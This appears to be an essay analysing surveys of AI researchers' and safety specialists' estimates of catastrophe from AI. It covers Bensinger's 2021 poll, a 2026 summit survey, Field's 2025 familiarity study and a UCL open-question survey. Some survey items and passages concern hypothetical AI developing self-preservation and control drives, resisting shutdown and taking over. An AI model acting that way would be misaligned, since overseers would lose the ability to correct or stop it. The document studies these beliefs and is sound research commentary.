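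The format matters for the superforecasters too. Their median estimates for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%. A gap could appear even if each forecaster were consistent, because the median of the products needn't equal the product of the medians. The group separately gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from AI that people had lost control of, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed by 2070. The longer period and the assumption about AGI should both raise the figure, so it doesn't contradict the 1%, but a newspaper could report either as "the superforecasters' estimate".

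Carlsmith changed his views only slightly after engaging with the superforecasters' written arguments. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was, and he wasn't sure how far to trust good short-term forecasters on events decades away. Sceptical and concerned forecasters who worked together on the subject in 2023 also mostly kept their views.

### Safety specialists in 2021

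Carlsmith also acknowledged that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it. Surveys of safety specialists draw on much the same group, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think, but they are useful for seeing how much people within that group still disagree.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (38%). They included researchers at OpenAI, at academic centres in Oxford and Berkeley, and at Bensinger's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about catastrophe from AI for many years. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first as a result of humanity doing too little technical safety research, and then as a result of AI systems not doing what the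 people deploying them intended.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research | about 30% | 20% |
| AI not doing what its deployers intended | about 40% | 30% |

Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%, and they varied partly by employer. On the question about intentions, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80%, while those from OpenAI averaged 21%. Staff at both places knew the arguments well, so unfamiliarity can't explain the gap. The MIRI respondents may have joined because they were already pessimistic, or become more pessimistic while working there. Removing those five people lowers the overall average only from 40% to about 35%, and plenty of disagreement remains.

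Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim similar to the one in the question about technical research. Only 11 of 19 did. He noted that knowing he thought the risk was high might have influenced some respondents.

Some of the spread came from respondents interpreting the questions differently. A "drastically" worse future could mean one in which everyone dies, or a very good one that could have been far better. One respondent who answered 50% to the question about intentions added that their answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading.

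Another survey of 75 safety researchers, completed at about the same time, found a mean of 23% and a median of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI. Its question also covered deliberate misuse, so its numbers should have been higher than Bensinger's, but they were lower. MIRI supplied a much smaller share of its respondents. Bensinger also let people write any number, while the other survey had them choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Wording and format may therefore affect specialists too, though nobody tested this by randomly assigning people to the two formats.

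### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leading people in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

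Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains little of the variation in risk estimates. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation between expected year and risk estimate was −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. In a sample of 59, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

Differences over what counts as disempowerment probably matter more, because people who expect the same events could still give different answers. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, though that might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people had deliberately handed it to a successor species that kept many human values.

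Attendees also thought dangers other than misaligned AI deserved attention. When the organisers asked where the field should put more or fewer resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more to go towards the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. On average, attendees slightly favoured putting fewer resources into the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, perhaps because they thought it already received a large share. A high catastrophe estimate in this group therefore doesn't always reflect the alignment problem alone.

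One critic of the survey objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their shared beliefs, then encouraged them to read memos by some of the most prominent proponents of those beliefs. The critic argued that polling such a group and reporting that "leaders and key thinkers" agree would mostly amplify views that were already widely heard. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

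The organiser accepted that the group was selected in this way, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the critic exaggerated the memos' influence. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, many attendees would have thought about the questions long before, and many had probably answered before reading much. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the event changed people's minds, but it doesn't make the invited group more representative. The organisers also warn in their write-up that the sample probably leans towards people who already took the risks seriously.

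Some of the bias could have lowered the average estimate. Another commenter listed groups that the summit might under-represent, including academic machine-learning researchers, MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development. Inviting more people from MIRI would probably have raised the average.

### How much disagreement is left

AI Impacts' 100-year question from 2023 is the closest match to the summit question. The median answer was 5%, a fifth of the summit's, and the mean was 14.4%, about 20 points lower. But the spread of answers was similar in the two groups, with a standard deviation of 22 points among the AI researchers and 24 points among the specialists.

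Imagine a sample with equal numbers from each group. Each group's mean would lie 9.85 points from the overall mean, so the share of the variance that comes from the difference between groups would be

9.85² / [9.85² + (22.2² + 24.2²)/2] ≈ 0.15

Whether someone was a summit attendee or an ordinary AI researcher would account for about 15% of the disagreement, and the other 85% would be between members of the same group. The surveys took place more than two years apart and used different wording, so some of that 15% may be due to those differences rather than to being a specialist.

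Acceptance of the alignment arguments could partly explain why the groups' estimates differ, since most people who build a career around AI safety presumably think the problem is real. It can explain less of the disagreement among specialists. If nearly all of them accept that alignment is a serious problem, asking whether they do can't distinguish someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% from someone who puts it at 70%. It would be more useful to ask how hard they think the problem is and how likely people are to regain control after a failure, because Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters differed widely on both.

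Specialists' estimates look closer together when compared as ratios. No attendee in the published summit sample gave less than 5%, and the upper quartile was under four times the lower one. On AI Impacts' general question about extinction, which had no time limit, the upper quartile was about twenty times the lower one. Half of the reviewers whose comments Open Philanthropy published gave 2% or less, even though they had read a whole report on the arguments. The absence of very low estimates at the summit may therefore be due more to who attends such events than to learning the arguments.

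## Severin Field's 2025 survey: familiarity with safety terms

Carlsmith's reviewers and the summit attendees knew the alignment arguments well and still disagreed widely about the risk. Most AI researchers have never studied those arguments, so familiarity might matter more in the wider field than among specialists. Field has come closest to testing this, by asking AI experts how well they knew four terms from safety research and comparing their answers with their views on AI risk. Those who knew the terms better were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. But the link is weak, and a handful of safety researchers could account for most of it.

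The paper reports no catastrophe estimates from respondents, although its title mentions "P(doom)". The closest measure is agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", at 43%. This is a poor substitute for a probability, because 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, so at least 20% agreed with both statements.

### Who answered

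Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 (10%) responded. Most of those invited had written machine-learning papers for NeurIPS. Another 100 or so were PhD students in machine learning, and about 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, the summer programme in which Field did the project.

The paper gives no dates for the survey. Respondents must have answered between June 2024, when one of the texts they read (Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*) came out, and January 2025, the date of the paper.

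The main results seem to come from about 80 people, not 111. Field reports p-values for many of the correlations, and the p-value for a given correlation depends on the number of respondents. For example, a correlation of 0.33 is listed with a p-value of 0.0025, which implies about 80 people. With 111 people, the p-value would have been about 0.0004. Field says that only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey.

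One chart lists ten safety researchers, but probably only seven rated the nine belief statements, because their average ratings (1.86, 4.29, 3.57 and so on) all match multiples of 1/7. By the same reasoning, there were 14 people from industry and about 55 academics.

### How many people knew the terms

Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine-learning terms and four safety terms. The safety terms were "the alignment problem", "instrumental convergence", "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are becoming more capable than people) and "coherent extrapolated volition" (an idea from 2004 that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

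Field combined the bottom two answers, "Never heard of it" and "Heard of it", into one figure, and reported the top two together for the safety terms.

| Term | Never heard of it or only heard of it: everyone | Same: academics | Know a fair amount or know it well: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% | 21% |
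| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% | 8% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% | – |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% | – |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% | – |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% | – |

The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure covers only those who said they knew a fair amount about it or knew it well. Another 16% knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true share also includes anyone who ticked "Heard of it", but the published figures don't separate them from those who had never heard the term.

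Even with that correction, most respondents knew little or nothing about one of the two main ideas behind the worry about AI. The alignment problem was much better known, but engineers often use "alignment" to mean training a chatbot to follow instructions politely. Someone who does that work could truthfully tick "Know it well" without having thought about extinction.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which is roughly what most machine-learning engineers routinely do. Yet 43% of respondents had at most heard of the term. Some of the 63% who were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence probably understood that idea too.

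The ratings could also be too high, because respondents assessed their own knowledge and did not have to define any terms. Some questionnaires include invented terms to identify people who overstate their knowledge, but all eight terms in Field's survey were real.

### Accepting the idea without knowing the term

Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), both before and after a short reading. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for them as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The table gives the percentage of all respondents who agreed with each statement before the reading, and the average rating in each group.

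| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
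| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

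About half of the respondents (51%) expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge, but only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. Even if all of that 21% agreed, the other 30% did not know the term that well, so most of the people who accepted something close to instrumental convergence were not very familiar with the term. Gates's interviews showed the same pattern for the alignment argument.

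The statement about self-preservation also drew similar ratings across professions. Safety researchers rated it about a third of a point higher than academics and industry researchers did, whereas the gap was at least 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Differences over instrumental convergence, at least as measured by this statement, therefore can't explain much of the disagreement between safety researchers and their colleagues.

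The groups differed far more on whether people can always turn AI off. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with this, because their ratings averaged 1.29 and so add up to 9, which is too low a total to include a 4. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed widely on whether people could regain control.

The responses to the statements about AGI are probably the most out of date. AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, and fewer researchers would likely say now that AGI is too far away to worry about or that existing methods can't produce it.

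### How familiarity went with belief

Field measured how familiarity with three of the safety terms correlated with agreement on five of the statements. A negative correlation means that people who knew the term better tended to agree less.

| Familiarity with | AIs will be tools | Risks are overstated | Can turn AI off | Self-preservation will emerge | Researchers should be concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
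| AI alignment problem | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The correlation that bears most directly on risk is −0.23, between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated. Familiarity therefore predicts about 5% of the variation in agreement (0.23² ≈ 0.053). If the answers followed a bell curve, a person with above-average familiarity would have a 57% chance of below-average agreement, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

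The uncertainty around this number is wide. To find a 95% interval for a correlation, statisticians first convert it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = −0.23, z is −0.234. With 111 people, the standard error is 1/√108 ≈ 0.096, so the interval for z runs from −0.423 to −0.046. Converting back gives correlations from about −0.40 to −0.05. With 80 people the interval is about −0.43 to −0.01. The true link could be moderately strong or almost nothing.

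The chart of these results overstates their statistical significance. According to its key, one asterisk means a p-value below 0.05, but the correlation of −0.10 has an asterisk, and its p-value would be about 0.3 even with 111 people. The asterisks seem to follow the size of the correlation, with one for 0.1, two for 0.2 and three for 0.3. With 80 people, only three or four of the fifteen correlations reach the 0.05 threshold. Chance alone would typically produce about one, so there is probably some real link between familiarity and these beliefs.

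However, familiarity with the three terms had almost no correlation with agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (−0.06, 0.06 and 0.09). If unfamiliarity were a major reason for dismissing the risk, a correlation should appear here too. Widespread agreement with the statement doesn't seem to explain the weak correlations, because responses varied almost as much (standard deviation 1.13) as those to the statement about overstated risks (1.19).

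Scalable oversight is a field of research and gives no reason to expect AI to seek power. Yet familiarity with it was almost as strongly associated with rejecting the "overstated" claim as familiarity with instrumental convergence was. Familiarity with the alignment problem, a better-known term, had a much weaker association. This roughly fits the selection explanation, because knowing the specialised terms is a sign that someone has spent time around safety researchers. It doesn't rule out learning, since anyone who has read about scalable oversight has probably also read the arguments for danger.

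### What seven people can do to a correlation

The correlations include the safety researchers, who are the most likely to know the terms and to be worried. Field suggests that dividing respondents by profession partly corrects for who chose to respond, but the paper divides only the averages this way, not the correlations.

Suppose that familiarity has no connection with belief among safety researchers, and none among everyone else. The pooled correlation then comes entirely from the difference between the two groups:

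r = p(1 − p) × (gap in x / SD of x) × (gap in y / SD of y)

Here p is the share of safety researchers, x is familiarity with instrumental convergence, and y is agreement that risks are overstated. Each gap is the difference between the two groups' averages, and the standard deviations (SD) are for the whole sample.

Seven people out of about 80 make p roughly 0.08. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the "overstated" statement and everyone else about 3.27, a gap of 1.4 standard deviations. The gap in familiarity is an assumption, because Field shows that safety researchers knew the safety terms better but doesn't give its size. A gap of 1.8 standard deviations would mean, for instance, that safety researchers averaged 3.5 on the scale from 0 to 4 and everyone else 1.1. Leaving out the minus sign, the result is

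0.08 × 0.92 × 1.8 × 1.4 ≈ 0.19

which is most of the observed 0.23. A correlation of only about 0.06 inside the two groups would supply the rest. With a smaller familiarity gap of 1.2 standard deviations, the safety researchers would produce a correlation of about 0.13. If all seven had ticked "Know it well", they might produce the whole 0.23.

The table below applies the same calculation to the other four statements, keeping the familiarity gap at 1.8. It compares the correlation that the safety researchers alone could produce with the one Field found.

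| Statement | Safety researchers | Everyone else | Expected from the group gap | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| Researchers should be concerned | 4.71 | 3.85 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Can turn AI off | 1.29 | 2.89 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| AIs will be tools | 2.57 | 3.10 | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| Self-preservation will emerge | 3.71 | 3.36 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The safety researchers could account for nearly all of the link between knowing the term and respondents' answers on the two statements about how much the risk matters. They could account for only about half of the link or less on the three statements about how AI systems will behave. So among AI researchers who don't work on safety, knowing the term may go with accepting some of the technical claims but have little to do with how worried they are about catastrophe.

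The sample is too small to establish that reading. With about 73 people left after removing the safety researchers, the margin of error on a correlation is roughly ±0.23, and the remaining correlations for the three technical statements are all smaller than that. They point in the same direction, but answers to the three statements overlap, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence.

Field also found that among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

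The first gap is 26 points, but the 15% is probably three people out of twenty. None of the seven safety researchers agreed with the statement. If all seven were among those twenty, removing them leaves three out of thirteen, or 23%. The gap then shrinks to 18 points, with a standard error of about 13, and could be due to chance. The second gap is 12 points, with a standard error of about 13 even with the safety researchers included.

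Even if the link disappeared when the specialists were excluded, learning the term could still explain how some of them became specialists. But the survey would then provide little evidence of how learning the term affects ordinary machine-learning researchers.

### Two clusters of belief

Field describes two worldviews among AI experts. One group sees AI as a "controllable tool". Its members tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated, and they would like AGI sooner. The other group sees AI as an "uncontrollable agent", expects self-preservation drives to emerge and wants researchers to be concerned. According to Field, the first group knows less about safety research.

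The evidence for this is a diagram in which Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and its p-value was below 0.05. The diagram shows which beliefs go together, but not whether people fall into separate groups. The same beliefs would still go together if researchers were spread evenly from relaxed to worried, with most of them in the middle. To test for two camps, an analyst would have to give each person a combined score and check whether few people fall in between.

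A correlation of 0.25 explains only 6% of the variance, which leaves plenty of room for mixed views. Someone can think that advanced AI will try to preserve itself and that a competent operator could still turn it off. People who want AGI "soon" averaged 3.4 on whether we can always turn AI off, while people who never want it averaged 1.8, which is the clearest contrast in the paper. But only about six people, or 7% of respondents, chose "never".

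Some of the clustering could come from the survey's format. Agreeing with any "tool" statement means being relaxed about AI, and agreeing with any "agent" statement means being worried. Respondents who tend to agree with any statement they are shown would therefore strengthen the correlations within each cluster. They would also weaken the negative correlations between the clusters, so it helps that Field included both kinds of statement.

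### Unfamiliarity or disagreement?

Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises". This cautious claim is very likely true of at least one respondent. Field also writes that lack of familiarity "strongly correlated" with a lower assessment of catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with correlations of −0.10, −0.21 and −0.23.

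The survey allows a rough comparison of disagreement and unfamiliarity as predictors of scepticism, because several of its statements concern premises of the argument for danger. Agreeing that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about had a correlation of 0.33 with thinking the risks are overstated, while familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23. These correlations correspond to 11% and 5% of the variance. Disagreement about a premise therefore predicted scepticism at least as well as unfamiliarity did.

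This comparison is somewhat unfair to Field. "Not worth worrying about" and "overstated" both dismiss a danger, so the 0.33 may partly reflect the same opinion measured twice. Familiarity is a different kind of question, so its correlation isn't inflated in this way. Single questions on five-point scales are also imprecise, which pulls correlations towards zero. If familiarity and the "overstated" rating each had a reliability of 0.7, a plausible value for one question, the true correlation would be 0.23/0.7 ≈ 0.33 in size. That is still modest, and the sample would still include the safety researchers.

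Expectations about timing don't seem to explain the link, at least. People familiar with instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to say that AGI is too far away (−0.14). Holding that answer fixed with the partial correlation formula gives

[−0.23 − (−0.14 × 0.33)] / √[(1 − 0.14²)(1 − 0.33²)] ≈ −0.20

which is almost as large as before. The shared cause that seemed so plausible in theory, expecting powerful AI soon, does little work here, although one agreement rating is a crude measure of when somebody expects AGI.

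In the same survey, respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a way of modelling how many variables depend on one another, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about (r = 0.28). A sceptic could use this to argue that people worry about AI because they don't know enough machine learning. Field notes that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, but attributes this to their interest in future systems. Markov random fields are also an older technique, so knowing them may partly reflect a respondent's age or research area. Whatever the reason, it would be one-sided to treat one correlation as evidence that ignorance causes scepticism and ignore a similar one that points the other way.

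The written answers contain both ignorance and informed disagreement. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AGI will develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". That idea does misrepresent Russell's argument. Another respondent used the vocabulary of the alignment literature to dispute its conclusion, writing that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal" and that current language models have no motivations of their own. A third thought the real danger was slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Field selected these answers for publication, so we can't tell from them which kind of scepticism is more common.

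A better test would exclude safety researchers and measure both familiarity with safety terms and catastrophe estimates among the rest. Researchers could also describe instrumental convergence without naming it and ask respondents whether they had come across the idea, which would separate knowing the argument from knowing the jargon. Even recalculating the existing correlations for the 55 or so academics would be useful, though the margin of error would be about 0.27.

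### Other surveys of familiarity

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers about their familiarity with AI safety in September and October 2019, although Field writes that no earlier study had systematically explored experts' familiarity with AI safety concepts. The 2019 survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), had 524 respondents, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of these, 3% said they were "not familiar at all" with AI safety, and 15% said they were "very familiar", described in the survey as having worked on the topic.

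These researchers seem much better informed than Field's, but they were rating their familiarity with a broader topic. Zhang and colleagues described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher who stops image classifiers from failing in fog could be "very familiar" with AI safety in this sense without ever having encountered the idea that a chess robot might resist being unplugged.

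In that survey too, people who knew more about AI safety were more likely to want institutions to review research for possible harms before publishing it. They were also somewhat more likely to want safety research prioritised, but the regression coefficients were small, at 0.100 and 0.086. Overall, 68% wanted safety prioritised more, so people evidently didn't need special knowledge to want this.

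Zhang and colleagues also found that the researchers gave significantly less importance than the American public to making sure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", although the researchers presumably knew far more about AI. This makes it harder to assume that concern simply rises with expertise, but it doesn't show that knowledge reduces concern, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

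The 2019 survey may allow the comparison that Field's lacks. Its researchers also asked about the long-run effects of HLMI, which is where the 2% median for an "extremely bad" outcome comes from, so they may have both a familiarity rating and a catastrophe estimate from many of the same people. Outsiders can't check, because the researchers promised respondents privacy and have not released individual answers. Any result would also describe the field as it was in 2019, when few people in it had used a large language model.

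No newer survey of AI researchers' familiarity with these concepts seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest is the March 2026 questionnaire in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Respondents rated how much they had heard or read about arguments that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, from "Nothing at all" to "Expert level", and also gave a probability. A survey of AI researchers needs both questions, and asking about arguments avoids counting people as unfamiliar with an idea they know by another name. But the respondents were a general audience who had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

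## The University College London survey: what researchers name unprompted

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", whereas AI Impacts, Gates and Field each described a danger and then asked researchers what they thought of it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment or control, which shows how rarely either subject is the first that comes to mind. The team published no catastrophe estimates, so the results can't be used to check whether people who accept the alignment problem give higher ones.

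### Who answered, and how the team sorted the answers

The team started from 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed a random sample of 99,516 of the 165,226 authors and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The analysis covers 4,260 people, 77% of them at universities or research organisations. This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveyed, because researchers can post a preprint without a leading conference accepting it. It also includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study AI.

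Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and read the answers instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned up to three to each answer. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam describes being the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The team does not report checking how often a second coder would have made the same choices.

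The table gives the eight most common worries, followed by the five codes closest to the subject of catastrophe.

| Worry | What the code covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | Fewer jobs for people | 7.1% |
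| Public understanding | Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | Changes to relationships and norms | 5.2% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Bias | Unfair results from AI systems | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values or under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
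| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

Alignment and control tied for ninth place with privacy, regulation and poor performance. Existential risk came sixteenth. These rankings depend partly on how finely the team divided the answers. For example, the team coded one researcher's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as disempowerment, although AI Impacts' extinction question would count such an outcome if it were permanent and severe. The last five rows of the table add up to 12.0%, but some answers may have received more than one of these codes, so the share of respondents who mentioned at least one of them is between 4.0% and 12.0%.

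Merging codes would also raise the counts for other worries. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Even the broadest count of catastrophe-related answers is about half that.

The code percentages add up to about 137%, so most answers probably received one code and a minority received two or three. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the 3% as the researchers who were "most worried" about existential risk, but some of them may have listed it alongside something else.

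The malicious use category could also include people with high catastrophe estimates. Ben, the invented researcher who gives 15% because he fears what governments will do with AI in a war, might well have been in it. One real respondent in this category had considered the rogue-AI scenario and dismissed it, saying the worry was people using "way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit".

### Sector, optimism and belief in AGI

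Karanam reports that the 3% figure was much the same in academia and industry. Researchers in companies were more likely to name hype (7%, against 4% in universities and research organisations) and jobs (9% against 7%), and more of them thought the public worries too much about AI's risks. So working at a company doesn't seem to make researchers more or less likely to name existential risk, though this comparison covers companies of every kind and provides no information about safety specialists.

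Belief in AGI made a larger difference. In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the question neither defined AGI nor gave a date. Among those who agreed, 5% named "existential risk/alignment", compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

It isn't clear whether the 5% and 1% combine the two codes. If they do, the quarter of respondents neutral about AGI would probably have had to name these worries roughly as often as the believers, or more often, to reach the overall totals. The figures make more sense if they describe existential risk alone.

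Researchers who expected AGI named existential risk more often than those who did not, by four percentage points. About 1,900 believers and 900 disbelievers answered, so the gap is nearly seven times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance. It agrees with Gates's finding that people who thought general AI would never exist seldom accepted the arguments. The correlation is only about 0.10, however, because 95% of the believers named something else. The believers were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that they were more likely to see more benefits than risks.

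The team also tested whether optimism was related to the worries, but its paper doesn't report the result. An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists differences between "optimist" and "pessimist" researchers among its main findings. It found that 54% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 33% thought them about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. Even if everyone who named existential risk thought the risks were greater, most of that 9% must have named something else.

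### What comes to mind first

An open question that asks for one worry measures *salience*, or how readily something comes to mind, which is different from belief. The UCL survey also gave respondents a list of ways in which AI could harm people's lives and let them tick as many as they liked. On that list, 77% of respondents ticked misinformation, but it appeared in only 8.8% of the free answers. The lower figure doesn't mean that most AI researchers think misinformation is harmless.

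A hypothetical researcher, Clara, agrees that nobody knows how to give a powerful system exactly the goals people want, and she puts the chance of extinction at 5%. Last month she had trouble convincing her father that a video of a politician was fake. When an email asks what one thing about AI worries her most, she answers "misinformation." Her answer is honest because misinformation is already happening, it has affected her family, and she can imagine doing something about it, whereas she thinks extinction is unlikely and perhaps decades away.

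Somebody who gives extinction a 1% chance might also name it, because nothing else on the list would kill everyone. Naming a worry is therefore an unreliable sign of a high estimate, and a low count of people who name it is consistent with almost any relationship between beliefs and estimates. In one hypothetical field, the half of researchers who accept the alignment problem might give an average estimate of 12% and the other half 4%, while in another field both halves average 8%. If the same 3% in each field happen to think of extinction when asked, the UCL question would produce identical results in both.

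Surveys of the public have found a similar gap. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% mentioned AI. When the polling company YouGov offered people a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% chose AI. In another survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction before 2100, and the median answer was about 15%. These surveys asked different people different questions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but expect to look silly if they bring it up. The first explanation seems unlikely for AI researchers in 2024, after a year of open letters and headlines on the subject. The second is easier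 to believe, since one of the UCL respondents complained about people who see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

Most researchers with high estimates may name something other than existential risk. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 47% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment under the general wording. If the same was true of the UCL sample, and everyone who named existential risk was in that 47%, then only 3.4/47, or about 7%, of the people with estimates that high named it. Using the broadest count of 12%, the share is about a quarter. These figures are rough because the samples differ. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports AI Impacts' 2024 survey, is a closer match in time.

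A sceptic could use this to question the probability estimates, since anyone who really believed there was a one-in-ten chance of human extinction would surely worry about that more than about fake news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes the related point that inside an AI lab a 10% estimate can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", while almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Some respondents who typed "10" probably did mean little more than "I can't rule it out". But people's worries often don't follow the size of the expected loss. Someone who lives on an earthquake fault may accept the official odds and still worry more about the mortgage. To separate the two explanations, a survey would have to ask the same people both questions, with the open one first, and then ask those with high estimates why they had named something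 else.

Salience also changes with the news, probably faster than belief does. The UCL researchers collected responses before the first reasoning models came out, and the public debate about extinction has become much more prominent since. The same question would probably produce more mentions of existential risk today, even if nobody's estimate had changed.

### Should surveys ask for probabilities?

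O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they distrust surveys like AI Impacts'. They object to treating researchers as experts with special knowledge of the future. They also think that asking for the probability of extinction hides the diversity and uncertainty normal in research, and leaves no room for people who see the risks differently. They note, too, that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Karanam adds that researchers' answers are valuable as evidence of current perceptions of risk, not as predictions.

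The answers to AI Impacts' question varied so widely that their standard deviation was larger than their mean, so the criticism that the question hides disagreement is only partly right. The question doesn't show how sure each person was, since a 10% from someone who has studied the subject for years looks the same as a 10% from someone who guessed. The open question doesn't show this either, but its advantage is that researchers could raise worries the survey's designers hadn't thought of.

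O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. That goes further than their evidence, because about half of those researchers called AGI inevitable. A researcher can expect AGI eventually and still worry more about how people use AI now.

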